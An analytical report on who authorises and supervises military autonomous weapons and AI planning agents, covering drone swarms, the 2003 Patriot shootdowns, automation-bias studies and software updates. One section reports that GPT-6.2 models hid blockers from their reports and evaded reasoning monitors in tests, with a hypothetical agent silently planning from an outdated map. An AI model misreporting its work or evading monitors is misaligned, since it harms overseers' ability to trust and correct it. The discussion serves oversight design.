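The current rules are poorly suited to software that chooses targets for other weapons. The directive covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities, so a planning agent in a headquarters is probably outside it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands drones. Bondar and Mande, who wrote the paper, want American forces to experiment with autonomy immediately, but they argue that when software assigns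 a target to a drone, the decision that matters happens in the software. If the drone only flies to the coordinates, a review of the drone alone will find no problem.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version would define human judgment and put the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A separate House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require appropriate levels of human command responsibility for autonomous weapons and other military AI. A statute would be harder to waive or rewrite than a directive, but the word "appropriate" would leave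 officials as much discretion as it does now.

### When a system crosses between units

Suppose one of the armed aircraft follows a launcher from its own brigade's area into the next. The first brigade has ordered weapons tight, and the second has ordered the more permissive weapons free. If the aircraft switches to weapons free automatically at the boundary, it becomes more dangerous without anyone deciding that it should. If it keeps its old orders, the second commander has an armed aircraft overhead that is following the first commander's rules.

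Air traffic controllers deal with a similar problem by handing over each aircraft explicitly, and a controller stays responsible until the next one accepts. An order for the armed aircraft could require the same kind of handover, with the stricter of the two brigades' rules in force until the second commander accepts control. If no one accepts, the aircraft returns to base. The force will lose some targets at boundaries under this rule, and an enemy who knows where the boundary is may drive along it to avoid attack.

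Shared software makes it harder to see when a weapon passes from one command to another, because the weapon may not move. CSIS would like an Army reconnaissance drone to be able to call on a Navy loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, when the Navy's is closer. That would save time, but an Army officer would know about the target, a Navy officer would have the weapon, and a program would have paired them. Each officer could reasonably think the other had checked for civilians. The order needs to name one person who can authorise each weapon's attack at any moment, and the software should block any pairing of a weapon with a target until that person has agreed.

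### When a swarm outlasts its controller or its target

A swarm may keep flying after an artillery shell destroys its control station. Militaries usually handle the loss of a commander through succession. If a ship's captain dies, the next senior officer takes over, and everyone aboard knows who that is. A swarm needs a line of succession that its software can use, such as an ordered list of three control stations, each with a cryptographic key so that an enemy can't add a fourth. If none of them responds, the permission to attack should expire after a set time. Letting the aircraft elect a leader among themselves may keep the search organised, but it does not give that leader authority to use force.

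The situation can also change between a swarm's launch and its arrival. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because a particular formation counts as a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, an area of over 300 square kilometres that may contain other tanks, including friendly ones.

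If the swarm starts looking for tanks one by one, it is attacking a class of target rather than the group the operator selected. That would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive, and nobody has approved it as one. Just Security asks the Pentagon to clarify the case. In the meantime, a cautious commander can write an order that limits the attack to tanks a sensor has tracked continuously since the operator chose them, and that requires a new decision from the operator if the track breaks. Over open desert, with no one else's tanks within 50 km, a commander might reasonably want to give the swarm more freedom, but should then use a weapon that has passed the senior review.

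### When an agent gives tasks to other agents

Suppose a staff officer asks a planning agent for a supply plan. The agent creates five helpers to assess fuel, roads, weather, ammunition and medical needs. Each helper creates five more, and each of those does the same. The officer is now responsible for 155 helpers but has instructed only the planning agent.

An agent can leave out a restriction each time it hands a task to a helper. If the officer says "don't contact other units" and agents omit this on 1 handover in 100, the chance that at least one of the 155 helpers never gets the instruction is about 79 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁵). In practice the chance could be higher, because a helper that never received the restriction can't pass it on. The headquarters should therefore put the restriction in the accounts that the agents use. A helper's account should never allow more than that of the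 agent that created it, just as a major can't give a captain authority that the major lacks. The officer should also set the maximum number of helpers and rounds.

Permissions will not make agents check one another's work. Groups of people are prone to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. A team of agents could fail in the same way if each agent assumes another will do the checking.

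When a duty belongs to a whole platoon, often no one takes responsibility for it, so a sergeant assigns it to one soldier. A headquarters could similarly give one agent in its planning team the sole task of looking for breaches of the order and reporting them to the officer. The officer would remain responsible, and the agent should run on a different model from the others so that it is less likely to share their blind spots.

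### Whether AI moves decisions up or down

Some features of AI draw decisions up the chain of command. A shared picture of the battlefield already tempts generals to micromanage, and targeting software adds to the temptation by also giving them a ranked list of targets. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform used in the Iran campaign, a permanent programme and in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces. CSIS contrasts this top-down approach with Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software. Volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew to meet the needs of front-line units rather than to help commanders micromanage them.

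Jamming and the number of drones are reasons to delegate more decisions to software. CSIS estimates that a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensors, an engineer, and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, 20 drones would need 60 to 120 people. If one operator takes charge of all 20, most of the discretion the others had passes to the software rather than to that operator.

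These pressures probably move decisions about single actions down into the machine, and decisions about limits up the chain of command. Decisions about limits also come earlier, because officials in Washington approve the design and a headquarters chooses settings that apply to every copy. The people in the middle stand to lose authority, such as the squadron officer who used to turn a general's intent into routes and the pilot who used to choose when to look again. This is an inference from how the systems work, and nobody seems to have measured it across a whole force. A commander can resist the trend by leaving some settings to the squadron, such as letting it tighten the search aircraft's reporting thresholds without asking permission.

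### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to build and supply uncrewed systems for all the services. The United States has 11 combatant commands, the top-level headquarters for regions such as the Pacific and tasks such as special operations, the newest of which dates from 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A planning effort called Project Agincourt is due to have the Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7.

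The president can create a combatant command under existing law, but must notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests. Support in Congress looked weak in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress passes no law, the secretary can delegate whatever authorities are available, according to the November planning memo that Vincent obtained.

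The plan would change the chain of command less than the name suggests. Ryan (2026), a commentator on military affairs, notes in an assessment of the founding memo that the new command is to support the existing regional commands. A brigade in the Pacific would still get permission to attack from its own superiors, and the three officials named in the directive would still conduct the senior review. The new commander would mainly influence which machines and software the brigade receives and how its operators are trained. Because the software comes with default settings, the commander would have considerable influence over how much the machines may do.

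If a fault appears in a drone that five regional commands use, each command can ground its own aircraft, but they may act days apart. A single headquarters that knows the software could ground them all at once. That would take aircraft away from commanders during operations, so planners will have to decide in advance whether the headquarters may order the grounding or only recommend it. A command that buys, promotes and tests a system also has reasons to be lenient in testing, so the Senate's version would need some outside check.

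*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service is to set up its own component of the command. The Army moved first. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an October 1 memo directed the Army's vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Army did this by renaming an existing headquarters. Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* reports that a three-star general will lead the new command and that its first trials will take place in ordinary formations. One corps will test an autonomous artillery battery, another an armoured reconnaissance company, and a third a company that breaches obstacles. Helicopter pilots will try controlling a drone's sensors from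 the cockpit.

The Army intends to leave command of the machines with the units that use them. Ukraine and Russia have created separate drone forces, but Major General Christopher Norrie, the Army's acting commander in Europe and Africa, said that the American approach was to decentralise and issue one-way attack drones down to squad level. Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026) reports that the Army has also closed its experimental 600-member drone battalion in Europe, over the objections of lawmakers from both parties. Spreading the drones across units means that the officer who authorises an attack knows the ground and the neighbouring troops, but also that thousands of junior leaders, rather than a few hundred specialists, need to understand what a statistical bound is and when it stops applying.

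### British, Australian, NATO and Chinese positions

America's closest partners use similar language about human involvement but publish less about who approves what. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this allows a human to be involved mainly beforehand, through design and limits on use. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but leave the levels of delegation to member states.

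Australia has described its approach as a system of control that runs from legal review and design, through testing, training and rules of engagement, to evaluation after an attack. Control therefore doesn't depend entirely on any single approval, which suits a weapon that may act when nobody can reach it. However, the people responsible for each stage can assume that another stage will catch a mistake. Australian units also still lack some of the detailed procedures they would need. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, drafts five for AI targeting because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

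In arms control talks, China has defined lethal autonomous weapons more narrowly than the United States does. Its 2018 paper for the United Nations discussions listed five characteristics of such a weapon, among them that no human intervenes while it operates and that nobody can stop it once it has started. The armed search aircraft would fall outside that definition because they accept a recall signal, though they clearly meet the American one. A 2022 Chinese paper proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons on similar criteria and regulating the rest. China could therefore support a ban and still field weapons that select their own targets. Both are diplomatic papers and contain little information about which Chinese officer may switch such a weapon on.

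The differences would matter most in a coalition. Suppose a British officer takes over an American swarm for the night. The American approval covers the weapon, but British law and policy govern what the officer may do with it. The British government may want a person to approve each attack, where the American government would let the swarm attack under the supervision of a person who can veto. The two countries can agree on the stricter level before the handover and lock it into the swarm's settings. If they have not, the officer can safely use the aircraft only for searching, with the weapons locked.

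## How human supervisors watch and intervene

Supervisors in the loop approve each action before the machine takes it, while supervisors on the loop watch the machine act and can stop it. Those on the loop have to notice mistakes early enough to intervene. For example, a British officer who borrows an American swarm may have full authority to recall it, but can use that authority only after noticing that something is wrong.

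### The steps of an intervention

Suppose one of the 20 search aircraft turns towards a village 2 km away that its order told it to avoid. At 30 metres a second, it will get there in 67 seconds. Before then, the supervisor has to:

1. notice that the aircraft has turned
2. judge whether the turn is a permitted variation or a fault
3. decide what to do, such as redirecting the aircraft or recalling it
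4. send the command
5. check that the aircraft obeys, and try something else if it does not

If a supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to judge it, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to send the command, the aircraft will be 50 metres from the village when the command goes out. That is too late, because the aircraft needs about 160 metres to turn. If judging took only 10 seconds, the aircraft would still be 650 metres away.

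Judging whether something is wrong is the hard step because the aircraft's normal behaviour varies. If an aircraft had a fixed route, software could sound an alarm whenever it strayed more than 50 metres, and nearly every alarm would indicate a real problem. But the search aircraft choose their own routes, so one that turns east may be looking at a barn, filling a gap left by a neighbour, or turning because of a software fault, and all three look the same on a map.

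An alarm can help only if someone decides how unusual behavior must be to trigger it. Suppose the 20 aircraft make 120 normal detours an hour, and the lengths of these detours follow a bell curve with an average of four minutes and a standard deviation of two. An alarm that sounds after six minutes will give the supervisor about 19 false alarms an hour. Setting it to eight minutes reduces that to about three an hour, and ten minutes to about one every six hours. But with the ten-minute setting, an aircraft stuck circling a pond will circle for ten minutes before the alarm alerts the supervisor.

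A false alarm distracts the supervisor, and if the supervisor cancels the detour, the aircraft misses whatever it would have found. A supervisor who cancels every odd-looking turn also makes the routes predictable, which helps the enemy. After enough false alarms, people start to dismiss the real ones. A missed fault can do far more harm in the armed version than in the unarmed one, so it makes sense to set a sensitive alarm for anything close to an attack and a less sensitive one for routes. The choice is harder in air defence, because firing at a friendly aircraft and failing to fire at a missile can both kill people.

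Supervisors judge the aircraft's turns faster when it sends a reason for each one, such as "possible vehicle, 300 metres east", along with the picture. They can then compare the reason with the order instead of guessing the reason from the flight path.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

The aircraft also ask questions, and answering them takes time away from watching. A supervisor's workload from questions is simple to calculate:

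share of the hour spent answering = aircraft × questions per aircraft per hour × seconds per decision ÷ 3,600

If each of the 20 aircraft needs six decisions an hour and each decision takes 20 seconds, the supervisor spends 40 minutes of every hour making decisions. That leaves 20 minutes for watching, or one minute per aircraft. At nine decisions per aircraft, making them takes the whole hour. At ten, it takes 67 minutes, so the supervisor falls behind by 20 decisions every hour.

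Trouble starts well before the hour is full, because questions don't arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and u is the share of the hour spent answering, the average wait before the supervisor gets to a question is:

average wait = seconds per decision × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

When the rate rises by a third, from six questions an hour to eight, the average wait quadruples from 20 seconds to 80. The supervisor is then busy 89 per cent of the time, and the wait is longer than the aircraft in the earlier example took to reach the village.

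A force can write limits on this workload into its doctrine, and it can adjust three factors. The table's baseline is a busy afternoon with ten questions an hour.

| Adjustment | Aircraft per supervisor | Questions per aircraft per hour | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 111% |
| Fewer aircraft | 12 | 10 | 67% |
| Fewer questions, by merging those about the same thing | 20 | 6 | 67% |
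| Wider freedom, by letting aircraft choose their own detours | 20 | 4 | 44% |

Giving each supervisor fewer aircraft is safest, but it needs more people, who must then coordinate with one another. Merging questions takes few resources, but software that treats two trucks as the same truck may hide the one that matters. Giving the aircraft wider freedom saves the most time in this example and is reasonable for detours. It would be a bad way to relieve a supervisor who is approving attacks, because the pressure to grant it will be greatest when the supervisor least understands what is happening.

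These averages also leave out emergencies. If a decoy sets off the same fault in all 20 aircraft, the supervisor gets 20 alarms at once and takes more than six minutes to reach the last one. A single command that stops the whole fleet would work much better in this case than 20 separate decisions.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The most closely studied military failure of supervision involves the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators in automatic mode can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist, and traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of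 space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but nothing worse happened. The Army came to trust the system and then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

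The first shootdown happened on the night of March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq. The British board of inquiry describes it in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as the self-defence rules allowed, and killed both men aboard, named in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) as Kevin Main and David Williams.

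The board found that the crew had followed their rules, and it listed many faults elsewhere. The criteria in Patriot's computer for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, so a descending jet could fit them. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

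The crew noticed the track at once and acted in time, but at the second step, judging what it was, they had almost nothing to go on except the system's own classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that might have identified the Tornado, and the Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Planners had also set the aircraft's route home without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were.

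After this, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but ordered crews to hold their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, this precaution led to the next shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The Register (2004) dates the loss to April 2 and names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

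The tactical director had taken a step that seemed cautious but increased the risk. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and doubts the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. The order prevented another shootdown, but it also took Patriot out of the war, and it was only by luck that no more Iraqi missiles came.

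The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The board blamed the shootdowns on three shortfalls: poor identification of friend and foe, too little information sharing between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

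Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If an air-defence system mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms along with the nine real ones. More than four in five alarms would be for friendly aircraft, so operators who trust every alarm can't do much good.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley supports parts of that recommendation but thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reports that the Army has since changed its procedures and training to reflect that the system can be wrong. But he found that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when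 events didn't follow the script. Patriot crews often had neither the time nor the knowledge to benefit from more control.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, and its doctrine statements let a ship's commander set the conditions for automatic fire. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses both systems to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

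| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | Auto SM |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | Auto-Special |
| Which one the service leans towards | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by sailors |
| How the service prepares crews | Drills in reacting fast and trusting the system | Several qualified sailors identify a radar track, even when the software could |
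| A notorious failure | Crews relied on wrong identifications in 2003 | A crew overrode a correct one in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human in the loop confirmed the mistaken engagement. They attribute this to the Army's guidance and drills, and to confidence left over from 1991.

The Navy had the opposite failure in July 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a fight with Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were under severe stress and had intelligence suggesting an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

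The comparison is good evidence that two services can use similar machines in very different ways, but weaker evidence about which way is safer, because it depends on a handful of incidents in very different places. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote to show its emphasis on human judgment dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may partly reflect what the Navy learned from that incident. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be at fault, but still tells crews to assume an unidentified contact is an enemy if time is short. A Navy crew following that instruction might also have fired at the Tornado.

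### Experiments on automation bias

Shootdowns are rare, so researchers have also tested automation bias in experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn showed 9,000 adults in nine countries a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked them to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then got advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

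Participants changed their answers more often when the description of the source inspired confidence. Automation bias also followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to AI might therefore make a supervisor worse at supervising.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could have worked out the right answer from the picture.

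| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and skill at the task. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

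The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the source had supposedly been tested. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers on advice from a source described as tested and 4.6 per cent on advice from one described as still in testing, while the public changed about 11.5 per cent either way. Kahn and colleagues see this as calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well a system performs. However, the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but a test report that overstated the source's reliability would have misled them.

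It is hard to say why the cadets did better. Their military education may have helped, but they had also chosen an army career and passed West Point's selection. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and AI was far more familiar by then. They were also much better at the task itself. They got 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Guessing would get half right, so many civilians had good reason to take advice from any source. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for selection or the passage of time.

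Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, although participants may have just felt sure of their first answer. A commander who worries only about supervisors trusting the machine too much will miss the more common mistake in this experiment.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. These errors are more likely for someone on the loop, who spends hours watching aircraft that seem to be fine. The cadets sat at a screen for a median of 12 minutes, with nobody's life at stake, and none had yet served as an officer. Kahn and colleagues would like to see the experiment repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers.

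A more reliable system may be harder to supervise. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If the search aircraft make one false report in 1,000 sorties, their supervisors will see one about every 50 days, and a new supervisor will have seen nearly a thousand correct sorties by then.

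### When an agent leaves out the problem

Supervising AI agents in a headquarters is also difficult because supervisors often learn what an agent did from the agent's own report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than an earlier one to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as before on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception".

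Suppose a planning agent cannot open the file that lists damaged bridges. It plans a supply route from an old map and submits the plan without mentioning the problem. The plan looks like any other, so the supervisor sees no sign that something went wrong. If an officer asked for a summary of problems, the summary would omit this one.

Ordinary software running outside the model can log every file the agent tries and fails to open. This log is a more dependable check than an instruction to report obstacles. Staff can compare it with the agent's report and send back any plan where the two don't match.

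Some developers also use software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi expects the method to soon have little value where it matters most, but thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage. This gives military staff another reason to watch what an agent does to files, accounts and messages as well as what it writes about them.

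### Whether oversight at machine speed is nominal

Critics argue that a human supervisor is a formality once machines act faster than people can think. Hawley's account of American air defence offers evidence for this view. For roughly 20 years, air-defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that was never clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials would say that a system met the requirement even if it had little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

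The time available to review each target depends on staffing as well as speed. Software helped US Central Command produce about 1,000 targets on the first day of its Iran campaign. One officer reviewing them around the clock would have 86 seconds per target. Ten officers would have over 14 minutes per target, which is enough to look at recent pictures and ask a question. A commander who assigns enough reviewers can therefore make approval of a target list more than a formality, but extra staff can't lengthen the 80 seconds before a missile hits a ship.

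Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that people exercise most of their judgment before launch. Officials approve the design, engineers set the criteria for a target, and commanders choose the area, time and mode. On this view, the person at the console is the last of many people who exercise control, and often the least important. ARI, which wants tighter rules on such weapons, partly agrees. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system, and that brittleness and opacity come from the design rather than the operators. It concludes that the government should certify these systems before awarding contracts.

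The Patriot record supports the defenders' view that the main decisions are made before an engagement. Nearly everything the British board criticised predated the Tornado's appearance on the radar, including the broad criteria, the rules on self-defence, the missing codes and the route home. With tighter criteria, the crew might never have had to decide within a minute whether to fire.

But nothing in the record suggests that people judge well before launch. Different people had set the criteria, planned the routes and shipped the communications equipment, and the gaps in their work coincided. Judgment before launch also cannot account for later changes, such as refugees on a road that was empty at take-off. The argument for relying on it is therefore convincing only if somebody has tested the earlier decisions together, under conditions like those of the mission, and if the permission to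 attack expires before those conditions are likely to change.

A commander can settle part of the dispute for a particular weapon by comparing how long an intervention takes with how long the supervisor has to make it. If an intervention takes 65 seconds and only 20 are available, the commander should plan as if there were no supervisor, and should use the weapon only if its limits would be acceptable without one. If ten minutes are available, supervision can work, but the force still has to find out whether it does. It could plant faults in an exercise and count how many the crew stop in time. By the rule of three, a crew that stops 30 out of 30 faults could still miss up to about one in ten.

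Multiplying the crew's miss rate on planted errors by the aircraft's own error rate estimates how often a sortie ends in an error that nobody stops, but only if the crew catch real errors at least as well as planted ones. If one sortie in 100 produces an error and the crew miss one error in ten, the estimate is one sortie in 1,000. The true rate could be higher, because a decoy that fools the classifier may well fool a person looking at the same picture.

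## How learning and software updates are controlled after fielding

An aircraft's failure rate and a crew's record of catching its errors both describe one version of the software. Armed forces rarely keep one version for long, because enemies invent new decoys, snow covers the fields, and developers find faults to fix. Each update may improve the system, but the force is then no longer operating exactly what it tested.

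### Learning, retraining and replacement

The software on the 20 search aircraft could learn from camera images during a mission. Engineers could instead retrain it between missions by collecting the images, training the same neural network on them and loading the updated network onto the aircraft. The force could also replace the software with a new version, perhaps one with a different design from another company.

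The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains models for uncrewed underwater vehicles that look for mines and other threats. The seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, as a Pentagon official explains on the website of Latent AI, one of five companies that supplied the retraining tools. An update used to take up to six months. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy cut this to a few days at an exercise in 2023. The tools then went into production, according to ExecutiveBiz, and another supplier, Domino Data Lab, now says the cycle takes six days. These figures show how fast the Navy can update a model, but not whether the update improves it.

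A headquarters usually updates its language models by replacing them. The Department of War (2026) has set a 30-day pace for adopting new commercial models, so a staff may get a largely new planning agent several times a year. An agent can also change without any training if it saves notes from one task and reads them during the next. For example, an agent that noted that a bridge was open may still plan convoys over it long after the enemy has destroyed it.

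There is much less evidence that forces have fielded weapons that learn during a mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* tells testers to record when and how often models are trained, and to look for new behaviour as a system learns. This suggests the department expects such systems, but doesn't show that it has any in service. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods mature.

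Replacing a model and retraining it affect the tested bound differently. After a replacement, testers can reuse their test cases, but the old failure rate is almost no evidence of how often the new model will fail. A retrained model usually gives most of the same answers as before, so testers can concentrate on the cases where its answers differ, though they still have to measure its failure rate again.

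If the aircraft learn in flight, the bound describes them only as they were at take-off. By evening, twenty identical copies may have become 20 different, untested models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a system that keeps learning can "forget" rare but important situations if its everyday work doesn't include them. After six weeks over farmland without seeing an ambulance, an aircraft might become worse at recognising one. An enemy could also repeatedly drive disguised launchers past an aircraft so that it learns to treat them as farm traffic.

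Engineers can reduce these risks by letting the software learn only minor things, such as how to correct for glare, and by restoring the approved version after every landing. The boundary monitor and the list of permitted actions should stay outside the part that learns.

### The update cycle

The table shows one sensible way to control retraining for the armed search aircraft. Its main principle is that the people who build an update should not also approve it.

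| Step | What happens | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Aircraft save images from eventful and uneventful flights, and people check what was really there | Squadron commander |
| Retrain | Engineers train the network on old and new images, and record which ones they used | Developers |
| Test | Testers compare the old and new versions on old cases, new cases and cases the developers have never seen | Independent testers |
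| Approve | An official checks the results against the limits of the existing approval | The official who answers for the weapon's safety |
| Release | Crews load the update, on a few aircraft first | Commander of the operation |
| Tell users | Crews learn what changed, what got worse and what nobody tested | Testers write the notice, and the squadron commander makes sure crews understand it |
| Monitor | Staff compare the aircraft's reports with what people find on the ground | Squadron commander |
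| Roll back | Crews restore the previous version or lock the weapons | Any officer supervising the aircraft |

Collecting the data can be the slowest step. According to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025), the Navy's data chief, Stuart Wagner, said that masses of sensor data were sitting unused aboard ships and aircraft. Retraining can also go wrong if the squadron saves only the images that fooled the classifier, because the model may get better at unusual cases and worse at ordinary ones.

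A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8 requires software teams to list the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Without such records, a team that finds a fault in one version can't easily tell which others share it. The instruction also requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security.

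Regression testing, which means testing the new version on old cases, catches updates that fix one thing and break another. For example, a headquarters that looked only at GPT-6.2 Astra's average results might have missed that the model leaves out obstacles more often than its predecessor. Testers also need to examine the version that will fly, because engineers often compress a model to fit an aircraft's computer, and compression can change its answers.

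Before release, the new version can run aboard the aircraft alongside the old one and record its answers without acting on them. If the fleet flies 140 sorties a week and each aircraft sees 200 vehicles per sortie, this produces 28,000 comparisons. If the two versions disagree about 1 per cent of the vehicles, people have only 280 images to check. Checking only the disagreements will not reveal mistakes that both versions make, or show where the new version would have steered the aircraft.

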